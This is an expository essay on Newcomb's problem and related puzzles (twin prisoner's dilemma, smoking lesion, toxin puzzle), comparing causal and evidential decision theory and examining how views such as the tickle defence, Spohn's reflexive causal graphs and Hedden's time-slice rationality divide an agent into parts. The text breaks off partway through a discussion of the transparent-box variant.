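# Who is choosing in Newcomb's problem: how decision theories divide an agent into parts

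## Newcomb's problem and the agent that decision theory takes for granted

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what each option will lead to. The standard answer is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. In most choices, it makes no difference how one interprets the outcome's probability, but it does in Newcomb-like problems, where something the agent cannot cause is correlated with what the agent chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the original case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The dispute that followed produced two rival theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT).

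Both theories take the agent as given. The agent is usually a person facing some options, but neither theory specifies whether it is that person at that moment, the same person over a lifetime, a computation that runs in more than one place, or a group. In Newcomb-like problems, the recommended choice can depend on which of these the agent is.

### The boxes and the two formulas

An agent stands before two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and the agent knows all of this.

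| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT holds that one should choose the act on whose supposition the expected outcome is best. CDT holds that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two side by side so that they differ in a single term. Let A be an act, let K be a full description of the things the act has no causal influence on, and let u be the utility of the outcome. Where K and A together fix the outcome, as they do here, the formulas come to this, with each sum running over all the possible Ks:

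EDT: V(A) = Σ Pr(K | A) × u(K and A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ Pr(K) × u(K and A)

Pr(K | A) is the probability of K given that the agent does A, and Pr(K) is the probability of K with no such supposition. (Where K and A leave the outcome open, both theories insert the same further average over what the act might bring about.)

For EDT the forecast is very probably one-boxing given that the agent one-boxes, and very probably two-boxing given that the agent two-boxes:

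One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

CDT treats the contents of the opaque box as already settled, so it uses the same probability p that the million is there to evaluate both choices. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so it is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is.

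One-boxers argue mainly from results, since people who take one box tend to end up rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that every one-boxer would have received $1,000 more by taking both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theory is the prevailing view among theorists who distinguish it from evidential decision theory.

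The theories differ only in how they treat K, and what belongs in K depends on what counts as the act. Isaacs and Levinstein sort the world into factors upstream and downstream of the agent's act. The forecast is upstream of the agent's reaching for a box, but functional decision theory places it downstream of the agent's decision procedure.

### Twins and smokers

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) replaced the predictor with a second person. Two prisoners sit in separate cells, and each can take or leave a transparent box holding $1,000. Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his $1,000.

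| | The other leaves his thousand | The other takes his thousand |
|---|---|---|
| You leave yours | $1,000,000 each | You $0, the other $1,001,000 |
| You take yours | You $1,001,000, the other $0 | $1,000 each |

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the two prisoners are psychological duplicates and know it. If each is 99% sure that the other will do the same as he does, EDT favours leaving the thousand, by the same $990,000 to $11,000 as above. CDT favours taking it, because neither prisoner's choice can affect the other's. Lewis would take the thousand however alike the two were.

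The two prisoners need to be only slightly alike for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. The theories disagree when the average of two probabilities, that the other prisoner matches you given that you take the thousand and that he matches you given that you leave it, exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If r is 0.001, the threshold is 0.5005. So a fellow prisoner who predicts your choice barely better than a coin toss is enough for a Newcomb-like problem, and Lewis thought real prisoner's dilemmas were "deplorably common".

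The smoking lesion problem replaces the predictor with a gene. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in the 1950s that smoking and lung cancer might share a genetic cause, and philosophers turned this into a thought experiment. Suppose that a gene both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer, that smoking itself does no harm, and that the agent enjoys it. CDT favours smoking. EDT, on the usual account, favours abstaining, because smoking is evidence of the gene. Demski points out in *Coherent Care* that this verdict for EDT is open to dispute, but most discussions start from it.

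### Whose acts go into the formula

Neither formula can be applied without a list of acts to substitute for A. Schwarz (2020) observes in *Objects of Choice* that even if we knew all of a rational agent's degrees of belief and utilities, we couldn't work out what it would do without also knowing its options. A wrong list can lead to bad advice. For example, if a person at a fork can only turn left or right but the list also includes flying, then flying may well have the highest expected utility, and the theory will recommend it.

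Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) set out the framework behind EDT, defined an act as "a proposition which is within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". A proposition here is something that may be true or false, such as that the agent takes both boxes. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) quotes this definition with approval. The definition rules out lifting off into the sky, but it relies on the idea of an agent and that agent's power, so one has to know who the agent is before using it.

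It is hard to see how the rest of the theory could supply the missing agent. In a later chapter, *Decision*, Jeffrey describes a single space of possibilities in which each point represents a choice by the decision-maker together with a state of the rest of nature. Every proposition in that space has a desirability, even if nobody can affect whether it is true; one can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one. So "I leave my thousand", "my twin and I both leave our thousands" and "it will be sunny tomorrow" all get their desirabilities in the same way, and nothing about those numbers distinguishes the agent's options from other propositions. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, adds that identifying the options takes causal judgment. This is a little awkward for Jeffrey, who built the system to do without causal notions.

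Schwarz offers a more explicit test of what an agent can do. Roughly, an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if suitably different beliefs and desires would have led to it. For the twins, "we both leave our thousands" is an option if we vary both prisoners' beliefs and desires together, but not if we vary only one prisoner's, because the other's choice then stays the same. The test therefore gives a definite answer only once someone has decided whose beliefs and desires to vary.

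Even the wording of an act presupposes an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the acts considered in deliberation as first-person propositions, such as "I take both boxes", which refer directly to the agent and fix the time and place of the decision.

### Who chooses, on what information, for whose benefit

Dividing an agent means choosing what counts as the decision-maker and what counts as its surroundings. The division determines who chooses, on what information, and for whose benefit. In ordinary problems, a person almost always chooses using their own information and for their own benefit, which may be why decision theorists seldom state the three separately.

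CDT's recommendation can depend on who is choosing, even when preferences stay the same. Two prisoners who choose separately face the four outcomes in the table, and in either column each does better by taking the thousand. If the pair makes a single choice and both must do the same thing, only two outcomes remain, $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each. The pair's choice causes what both prisoners do, so CDT, like EDT, recommends leaving the thousands in their boxes.

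A single prisoner can draw up a similar table. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, sort the possibilities by whether the partner plays as you do, and in the matching column the comparison is again a million against a thousand. They regard this table as a mistake where the partner's choice is causally independent of yours, because it hides that taking the thousand is better whatever the partner does. That seems right for a causal decision theorist advising one prisoner, but it does not apply to the pair, because a pair that must act alike cannot reach the unmatched outcomes. More generally, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that when several agents combine into one, the larger agent's options can differ from those of its members. This leaves open whether the pair should count as the chooser, which is the philosopher Susan Hurley's question of which unit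 should act.

Second, we must settle what information the agent bases its choice on. Suppose the opaque box turns to glass before the agent decides. Once the agent has seen what is inside, Pr(K | A) is 1 for the contents it sees, whichever act A is. So EDT favours two-boxing by $1,000, just as CDT does, whether the box is full or empty.

Jeffrey's figures for the smoking case show the same reversal. His smoker gives a probability of 0.3 to having the bad version of the gene. Her probability of cancer is 9.3% given that she continues to smoke and 2.5% given that she quits, and quitting comes out ahead by 1.8 on his scale of desirability. If she became certain that she had the bad version, her probability of cancer would be 20% whatever she did, and continuing would come out ahead by 4.2. If she became certain that she had the good version, it would be 1% whatever she did, and continuing would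 come out ahead by 4.96. So EDT favours quitting while she is uncertain, but continuing once she knows which version she has, whichever it is. To say what "the smoker" should do, one has to specify what the chooser knows about her gene.

Whose benefit counts can change the choice even when the chooser and what it knows stay the same. If the two prisoners no longer have to act alike, the pair has four joint acts to choose from. If the pair chooses to maximize their combined winnings, it will have both leave their thousands, for a total of $2,000,000 against $1,001,000 for the next best act. If it chooses to maximize the first prisoner's winnings alone, it will have him take his thousand and the other leave his, which gives the first prisoner $1,001,000.

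### Policies and the ex ante standpoint

The comparisons so far have been between single acts, but one can also compare policies. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it may face; Demski describes it as a function from observations to actions. One can evaluate a policy from the ex ante standpoint, before the agent learns anything in the problem.

A game in the blog essay *You're Not One "You"* shows that evaluating a policy and evaluating an act can favour different choices. Somebody tosses a fair coin. On tails, the agent can pay $1. On heads, the agent receives $2, but only if a nearly infallible predictor has forecast that the agent would pay on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin lands tails, paying costs $1 and gains nothing, so both CDT and EDT favour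 refusing.

The essay then splits the agent into three people. Alice accepts the game, Bob collects the $2 on heads, and Clare has to pay on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who care only about themselves. Alice wants Clare to pay, but Clare sees no reason to. According to the essay, the one-person game has the same structure, and the choice of whose expected value a rational agent should maximise is a "free parameter".

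The example slightly conflates who benefits with what information the choice is based on, though. If Clare came to care about Bob's winnings as much as her own, she would still refuse to pay, because the coin landed tails and Bob gets nothing either way. To agree with Alice, she must also take the ex ante standpoint, weighing the toss as it looked before the coin landed.

In Newcomb's problem, CDT's verdict changes from the ex ante standpoint. Suppose the agent can settle its disposition before the predictor makes a forecast that depends on it. The choice of disposition then causally affects the contents of the opaque box, and CDT's formula gives an expected value of $990,000 for a disposition to one-box and $11,000 for a disposition to two-box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a causal decision theorist can accept this and hold that it is rational to cultivate the disposition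 to one-box but irrational to one-box when the time comes. The tension would go away if the agent could irrevocably fix its later choice in advance.

When an agent cannot bind itself, a policy may not be an option at all. According to a common view described in the encyclopedia, the rule of maximising utility applies only to what an agent can adopt at will, immediately. An agent cannot carry out a sequence of choices that way, because it has to make each choice when its time comes, and the sequence is rational if the choices in it are. This rule is reasonable for an agent that exists at a single moment. But Demski thinks of an agent as a collection of related decisions with a common purpose, and the policy is the natural thing to assess for an agent of that kind.

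## Parts of one mind: desires, deliberation and the act

A single choice at a single moment still has parts. A person has beliefs and desires, works out from them what to do, and then reaches for a box or a cigarette. CDT and EDT both evaluate the final act, but neither specifies whether the earlier stages are part of the chooser or part of the chooser's circumstances. If the beliefs and desires count as circumstances, the chooser can use them as evidence, and EDT may then recommend the same act as CDT. If they count as part of the choice, CDT may recommend one-boxing.

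### The tickle defence

EDT seems to recommend abstaining in the smoking lesion problem because smoking is evidence of the gene. In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that smoking stops being evidence of the gene once the smoker knows her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after an imagined feeling that reveals the hidden cause. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) describes a tickle in the little finger that occurs only when the predictor has put the million in the box. Someone who has checked for the tickle learns nothing more about the box from her own choice.

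Real choices rarely come with such a feeling. Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, which he called a metatickle, in her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. He assumed that the gene makes a rational person smoke by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking the best act. She can identify them by introspection, and once she has, smoking gives her no further evidence of the gene, because the gene affected the act only through them.

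Suppose that 50 in 100 people have the gene, and that it always causes cancer. It leads to smoking only through a craving, which 40 of the 50 carriers and 10 of the 50 non-carriers have. Nine in ten people with the craving smoke, as do one in ten people without it.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Craving | 45 people, 36 with the gene | 5 people, 4 with the gene |
| No craving | 5 people, 1 with the gene | 45 people, 9 with the gene |
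| Everyone | 50 people, 37 with the gene | 50 people, 13 with the gene |

Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 10 and cancer is worth −100. An agent who does not know whether she has the craving uses the bottom row. Smoking is then worth 10 − 74 = −64 and abstaining −26, so EDT favours abstaining. An agent who knows that she has the craving uses the top row, where 80% of smokers and 80% of abstainers carry the gene. Smoking is then worth −70 and abstaining −80. If she knows that she lacks the craving, the proportion is 20% for both, so smoking is worth −10 and abstaining −20. EDT therefore favours smoking by 10 whether or not she finds the craving, and CDT favours it by the same amount. EDT's recommendation changes once this agent notices whether she has the craving, whereas Jeffrey's smoker in the earlier example had to learn which version of the gene she had.

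The defence fails if the gene also causes smoking in some way other than through the craving. If it also made people light cigarettes absent-mindedly, then among people with the craving, smokers would carry the gene more often than abstainers, and smoking would still be bad news.

For Newcomb's problem, Eells supposed that whatever the predictor detects also influences the choice through the agent's beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows what these are, the million is equally probable whichever act she considers. EDT's calculation is then the same as CDT's, and it recommends two-boxing. Jeffrey reached the same result without assuming a common cause. He argued that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has when deliberation ends, and that a prisoner who has settled on a preference by then knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting.

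The tickle defence therefore treats an agent's beliefs and desires as given. She regards them as facts she has found out, like the rules of the game, and chooses only her act.

*Egan and Agents* proposes a repair of EDT that needs no introspection. In its example, taken from Huw Price, Coco loves chocolate and gets migraines. A bodily state causes both his appetite for chocolate and his later headaches, and the chocolate itself is harmless. Coco is to suppose first that he is in that state and then that he is not, and he will see that in either case one of his two possible acts would give him misleading evidence. He should then calculate as if the state were equally probable whether or not he eats the chocolate, and eat it. Coco doesn't have to know his own desires, but he does have to know that the state is causally independent of his choice. The essay concedes that this appeal to causation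 might be contested.

### Whether deliberation gets that far

Eells and Jeffrey described an agent who has finished deliberating. In 1982 Brian Skyrms asked whether deliberation would ever bring her to that point. Let p be the agent's probability, while she is still deliberating, that she will take both boxes. p affects her view of what the predictor did, which affects the expected value of each act, which then affects p. Skyrms assumed that p moves towards whichever act currently has the higher expected value for EDT. To represent the metatickle, he also assumed that the gap between Pr(million | one-box) and Pr(million | two-box) shrinks as she becomes more certain what she will do, and is zero when p is 0 or 1.

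The payoffs make the two acts equally good when the gap is 0.001, which is Lewis's threshold for the two prisoners in another form. Two-boxing looks better when the gap is smaller. Suppose the agent starts undecided, with p at 0.5 and the gap at 0.98. One-boxing looks far better, so p falls and the gap shrinks. If the gap dropped below 0.001, p would rise again, so the agent settles where the gap is exactly 0.001. If the gap is proportional to p(1 − p), this happens when p is about 0.00026, and she is 99.97% sure that she will one-box. In Skyrms's words, she is "almost sure that one box is the way to go", but she never becomes certain. She ends up certain of two-boxing only if she started more than 99.97% sure of it. The two theories still disagree, since CDT rules out one-boxing.

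Eells replied that an agent who feels some urgency to act will avoid lingering in indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of the agent's preferences as EDT represents them, so Eells was in effect proposing a new decision theory. It is also unclear why urgency should lead the agent to take both boxes, since an agent who is already 99.97% sure of one-boxing could just as easily be hurried into taking one.

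Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for p but changes the assumption about the gap. Skyrms's agent stops deliberating when the two acts are tied, even though her choice would still give her some information about the box. Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop there. His agent goes on examining her own attitudes, so the two conditional probabilities keep moving towards each other whatever p is, and once they are equal they stay equal. She may lean towards one-boxing at first, but when the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing starts to look better and p rises. From nearly every starting point, she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. The tie at which Skyrms's agent stops is fragile, because narrowing the gap slightly further is enough to make p change again.

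This conclusion follows fairly directly from the assumption that the gap keeps closing, but Huttegger does not claim that it always does. If an agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she could ever learn by introspection, some of the gap remains after all her deliberation. She then does not expect to act with what Huttegger calls integrity, which means choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts. He concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only where the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent. This is weaker than Frank Ramsey's thesis that a person's present choice is never evidence, for that person at that moment, about anything in the past.

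With Newcomb's payoffs, Huttegger's condition is demanding. EDT keeps recommending one box as long as the remaining gap is larger than 0.001, so the predictor needs only a very slight advantage over the agent's self-knowledge. Huttegger grants that believing in such hidden influences is not obviously irrational, and many people would probably admit to some. David Lewis had objected in 1981 that decision theory should also advise the partly rational, including people who cannot tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger answers that a comparison of two theories should use the best version of each, and that CDT is demanding too, since its user has to weigh every relevant causal relationship. That seems a fair way to compare the theories, but it leaves EDT's advice to ordinary people largely unchanged.

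In these models, the chooser includes the whole course of her deliberation, during which her estimate of what she will do changes. The models treat the hidden influences as given, even though they are also in her head.

### The decision as a cause of the prediction

Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing for decades before he changed his mind. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) separates the decision from the act to argue that a causal decision theorist should take one box.

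His argument uses causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction each have an arrow to the money, but no arrow joins them. Spohn adds a node for the agent's decision situation, the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He calls the larger graph reflexive because it includes the agent's own deciding. Eells had drawn a graph of this kind, in which some unknown earlier factor influences both the prediction and the decision situation. An agent who knows her decision situation then learns nothing about the prediction from her act, so she should two-box. Spohn leaves out the unknown factor and makes the decision situation itself the cause of both the act and the prediction. CDT's own formula then favours deciding to one-box, just as it favoured a one-boxing disposition that the agent settled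 before the prediction. This involves no backward causation, because the decision comes before the prediction.

Spohn compares three stories about smoking. If smoking causes cancer, one should not smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, one should smoke. In the third story, the desire causes cancer by a route that does not involve smoking. A rational person should then not have the desire, and so should not smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem is like the third story.

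This is advice about what to decide. To turn it into advice about the act, Spohn removes the decision node again. The decision was a common cause of the act and the prediction, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them to represent the remaining correlation. Arrows normally follow the order of time, so this one would run from the prediction to the act. But causal decision theorists of Spohn's kind delete every arrow into an act, because they treat the act as up to the agent. Deleting this one would lose the correlation, so Spohn stipulates that it runs from the act to the prediction. He stresses that the arrow represents the decision's influence and implies no backward causation. His reason is that it should make no difference to the causal structure whether the decision's other effects come before or after the act. With this arrow, the act is credited with the decision's effects,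 and the calculation gives the same result as EDT.

A causal decision theorist can refuse to give the act that credit. In the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, someone offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. The money depends only on the intention, which a brain scanner can detect, so by noon you have no reason to drink. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, takes both this puzzle and Newcomb's problem to show that you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. If Burgess is right, Spohn has found a good reason to decide to one-box, but no reason to leave the thousand behind when you act.

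Spohn's answer depends on a strict idea of deciding, which includes refusing to reconsider. On this view, someone who expects to decide again tomorrow has not decided tonight. Spohn accepts that a person who makes up her mind only at noon should not drink the toxin. The dispute is therefore about whether the person standing in front of the boxes still has a decision to make.

The agent in the toxin puzzle hears of the offer in time to decide before midnight, but in Newcomb's problem she may hear of the boxes only after the predictor has made its forecast. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along by being rational, and that deliberation reveals this to her. He points out that people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits that this suggestion may be the weak part of his account, and it does look weak. His model doesn't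 help an agent who discovers that she was committed to two-boxing all along, since the opaque box is probably empty and one-boxing now would not fill it. The model works much better for an agent who can decide before the prediction than for one who hears of the boxes afterwards.

Spohn and Eells disagree about whether an agent's beliefs and desires are given or are part of what the agent chooses. For Eells, the agent finds out what they are and then chooses an act. Spohn places the choice in the decision situation itself, so the act merely carries it out, and he takes as given only the way the predictor reads decisions.

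### A decision that takes time

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, offer Spohn what they call a friendly amendment. In their version of the game, a predictor interviews each contestant before the show. They treat the contestant's decision as a process, not a momentary event. It has begun by the time of the interview and ends when she takes one box or two, and Spohn's common cause is its first stage. The process holds together because a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices cohere over time.

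They compare the decision to a golf swing. The ball has already left the club when the golfer follows through, so the follow-through cannot affect its flight. A golfer with a sore shoulder might conclude that she should stop swinging as soon as she has hit the ball, since this spares her shoulder whether the shot was good or bad. But she would play badly, because a golfer who is going to stop short does not hit the ball well. In the same way, they argue, a contestant who is going to take the thousand does not come across as a one-boxer in the interview.

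Suppose the contestant falls ill before the show and a friend, whom the predictor never interviewed, plays in her place. Viger and colleagues agree that the friend should take both boxes. She faces the same boxes with the same contents, but the interview was not part of her decision. For the original contestant, the interview and everything after it are part of the chooser, while the predictor's accuracy and the rules of the game are taken as given.

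Lewis held that a one-boxer who won the million would have been $1,000 richer had she taken both boxes. Viger and colleagues deny this, arguing that she would have taken both only if her psychology had already been different, in which case the predictor would have noticed and left the opaque box empty. Lewis's method keeps the past fixed and imagines a tiny violation of the laws of nature just before the choice. Viger and colleagues reply that such a last-minute switch would not fit her psychological history and would therefore be irrational.

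Coherence alone does not favour one box, though. Their own story includes a philosophy student who accepts the case for two-boxing, coherently takes both boxes and wins $1,000. One-boxing is favoured because the whole process pays more when it ends that way, and this helps only someone who can choose the whole process. The golfer can plan her swing before she starts it, but a contestant who first thinks about the matter on stage is like a golfer who has already hit the ball. The three philosophers concede that by then she can no longer influence the predictor, but they say she should realise that whatever she does next will follow from a process the predictor has already read. This is close to EDT's reason for one-boxing, although they present their argument as causal.

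They also imagine a version in which opening the box with the thousand nearly always releases a trapdoor under the million. They suspect that few two-boxers would take the thousand there. They are surely right, but a causal decision theorist can easily explain this, because taking the thousand in that version causes the loss of the million.

### Choices as news about the chooser

An agent who cannot learn everything about her character through introspection may still learn about it from what she does. *Egan and Agents* discusses a case of this kind from Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and is fairly sure he isn't one, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press. CDT recommends pressing, because it uses his present low probability of being a psychopath. EDT recommends not pressing, because it uses the high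 probability he would have if he pressed. Most people agree with EDT here. If Paul could tell from his desires alone whether he was a psychopath, the two theories would agree, as they do for the smoker who notices her craving.

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec built a model of choice around this lack of self-knowledge. In their self-signalling model, people choose partly for the outcome and partly for what the choice will reveal to them about themselves. A simple version adds the two:

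Total utility of x = u(x) + λ × Σ Pr(t | x) × v(t)

Here u(x) is the utility of the outcome of choosing x, t is a trait the chooser may have, v(t) is how much she would like to find that she has it, and λ is the weight she gives to such news. The sum runs over the possible traits, and Bodner and Prelec call it diagnostic utility. *A Response to Prelec* discusses cases where the two parts favor different choices, such as a Calvinist tempted by a single pleasant sin, or an ex-smoker who would like just one cigarette.

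Suppose the ex-smoker values the cigarette at 2, being strong-willed at 10 and being weak-willed at 0. She thinks she is 70% likely to be strong-willed if she refrains and 30% likely if she smokes. When λ is 1, refraining is worth 7 and smoking is worth 2 + 3 = 5, so she refrains. If λ is below 0.5, she smokes.

She may also realise that she is refraining in order to think well of herself. If weak-willed people would refrain for the same reason, refraining is no evidence of a strong will, and her probability of being strong-willed stays at its starting value, say 50%. Refraining is now worth only 5. But if a lapse would still prove her weak-willed, smoking is worth 2, so she refrains anyway, without any gain in self-esteem. Unlike the smoker in the tickle defence, who lost both the good news and the bad by knowing her own mind, the ex-smoker loses only the good news, because she understands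 her motive but not her trait.

The formula contains the same kind of conditional probability as EDT's, but using it does not commit anyone to EDT. If the chooser enjoys thinking well of herself, her act causes that enjoyment, and CDT can count it among the act's consequences. Nozick made a similar point in 1993, in a passage that Viger and colleagues quote. He wrote that acting like a certain kind of person may not make you one, but it can make it easier to keep up an image of yourself as one. The enjoyment would not give a causal decision theorist a reason to one-box for the sake of the million, because it does not affect whether the money is in the box.

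Bodner and Prelec divide the person into one part that acts and another that watches and draws conclusions. The trait is already fixed, so neither part can change it by choosing. Wolff, in *Self-Image, Self-Signaling, and the Socially Adapted Mind*, doubts that the second part exists. People in everyday life have good reason to care what others conclude from their behaviour, and Wolff argues that they carry this habit into laboratory experiments, where it looks like signalling to oneself. On this account, the self-image people seem to want is a reputation, and the audience for the choice is other people rather than a part of the chooser.

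## Each moment of a person as a separate chooser

The golf-swing argument treated everything from a contestant's interview to her final choice as one long decision. Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) instead treats each moment of a person as a separate chooser. A time-slice is a person at one moment, with the evidence and aims they have then. Hedden thinks that, for purposes of rational evaluation, two time-slices of one person are related much as two different people are.

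The view consists of two claims. The first, Synchronicity, is that the attitudes you ought to have at a given time do not depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times. The second, Impartiality, is that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should affect what you think now in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes do.

An apparent counterexample to this view is Hedden's Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches to a new interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, yet nobody objects when the physicists at a conference disagree just as widely. Hedden argues that this is because the physicists have different evidence, while Frank's time-slices all have the same evidence. He believes that any body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief, so two physicists who shared all their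 evidence and still disagreed would also fall short of ideal rationality. Many philosophers deny that evidence always supports only one state of belief. Hedden notes that a time-slice theorist could do without this claim and say instead that it is irrational at any moment to be disposed to drop one's present beliefs for no reason.

### Duplicates and lost memories

Hedden has two reasons for cutting the person up this finely, and he tests both on Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. The rule says that when you learn E, your new probability for any claim H should be your old probability for H given E:

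P_new(H) = P_old(H | E)

Conditionalization ties a person's new beliefs to that same person's old ones, so applying it requires knowing who is the same person as whom. Suppose a machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body, and builds two exact duplicates of her, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as both, as one, or as neither. But to work out what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe about quantum mechanics, it seems enough to know what evidence she has. Conditionalization makes the answer depend on the dispute about survival, and Hedden concludes that the requirements of rationality should not mention personal identity at all. He also argues against replacing identity with psychological continuity, because continuity comes in degrees, which would be hard to build into the formula, and because being continuous with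 somebody is no more a reason to share her opinions than being identical to her is.

His second reason is a moderate internalism, the view that what you ought to believe depends only on your present mental state. In a case he borrows from Frank Arntzenius, a coin toss sends a traveller to Shangri La either through the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, the guardians replace her memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. If she goes through the mountains, she should be certain of her route on the way, but her probability should drop to 50% once she arrives, because she would have the same memories either way. Conditionalization would leave her certain, since she has learned nothing new about her route. It would also require people to stay certain of what they had for breakfast after they had forgotten it. Hedden would instead have people work out their probabilities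 afresh at each moment, from the one rational set of starting probabilities and their current evidence. This gives the same results as conditionalization as long as a person only gains evidence.

Internalism supports Synchronicity but not Impartiality. A woman who remembers resolving to do something has that memory in her present mental state, so an internalist could still say that she ought to keep the resolutions she remembers. Only Impartiality rules this out, by giving her own past resolution the same standing as somebody else's. Hedden's only support for Impartiality comes from the puzzles about identity. Those are also puzzles about belief, so he needs a further argument to reach conclusions about action.

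### Sequences of choices that end badly

In his doctoral thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) argues that a person's options at a given time are only the decisions she can make at that time. He considers a hiker at a swollen creek. She could wade across, and it would be the best thing to do, but she doubts that she can. It would be bizarre to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. So an option must be something she can do and believes she can do, and which options she has must depend only on her present beliefs and desires. Decisions meet these conditions, but wading across does not. Neither does a series of acts spread over forty years, because the later acts need the cooperation of her later time-slices. She can decide today to carry out the whole series, but it makes no sense to ask whether the series itself was a rational choice.

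People can choose sensibly at every step and still end up with something they never wanted. Hedden adapts an example from Derek Parfit. A Russian nobleman of 20 is a fervent leftist who knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. His younger and older selves are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers to donate regardless of what the other does, but if both donate, the donations cancel out, and both would rather have kept the money.

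Whether either of them was irrational depends on what the young man believed about his influence over the old one. If he rightly believed he could determine what the old man would do, he should have decided both to give to the left now and to give nothing to the right later, and it was irrational to leave the later decision open. If he believed he had no such control, or wrongly believed he had it, both men may have decided rationally.

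The nobleman's values change, but the same thing can happen to someone whose values stay fixed. Suppose a bettor thinks E is 50% likely and H is 75% likely given E. But if she learns E, her probability for H will be 65%, contrary to Conditionalization. A bookie offers her the first two bets below now and the third only if she learns E.

| | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
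| Second bet | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Third bet | −$35 | +$65 | not offered |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet has an expected value of zero by her own probabilities at the time, so a bonus of one cent per round is enough to make her accept. She then loses $5, less a cent or two, whatever happens. Philosophers have used such sure losses to argue that breaking Conditionalization is irrational. Hedden answers that two prisoners can predictably reach a result that both dislike without either being irrational, and that the argument relies on the assumption that this cannot happen between two time-slices of one person. He grants that the earlier and later bettor, unlike the prisoners, care about each other. They lose money because they disagree about how to serve their shared interests.

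Some sequences of choices still look foolish. In Doody's *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, somebody pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back. Doody thinks this looks foolish because we like to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves, and the trader has passed up a chance to hide something unflattering. For Hedden, someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple may still be irrational, because no set of reasons could support all three preferences, whether or not she loses money by them.

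A different kind of bad sequence comes from values that a person cannot compare. Another of Hedden's characters has no preference between a scuba trip and a safari, and adding $50 to either would not give her one. She puts $50 in the box with the scuba ticket, and later takes the box with the safari ticket. Neither choice went against her preferences, but she would rather have had the safari and the $50. Sarah Moss (2015), in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, builds her version of time-slice theory around agents who are torn between different interpretations of their situation. She argues that we should judge them as we judge people torn between values they cannot compare, and that such analogies with ethics strongly support time-slice theories. Her case therefore rests less on personal identity than Hedden's does.

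### Two selves and two transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The left box holds $1,000. The right box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor is again right 99% of the time, and the agent hears about the game before the predictor makes its forecast.

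The earlier self does not know what the right box will hold. If she is going to take one box whatever she sees, she can expect $990,000, against $11,000 if she is going to take both. So she wants the later self to take one box. The later self looks at the boxes and finds herself in one of two situations:

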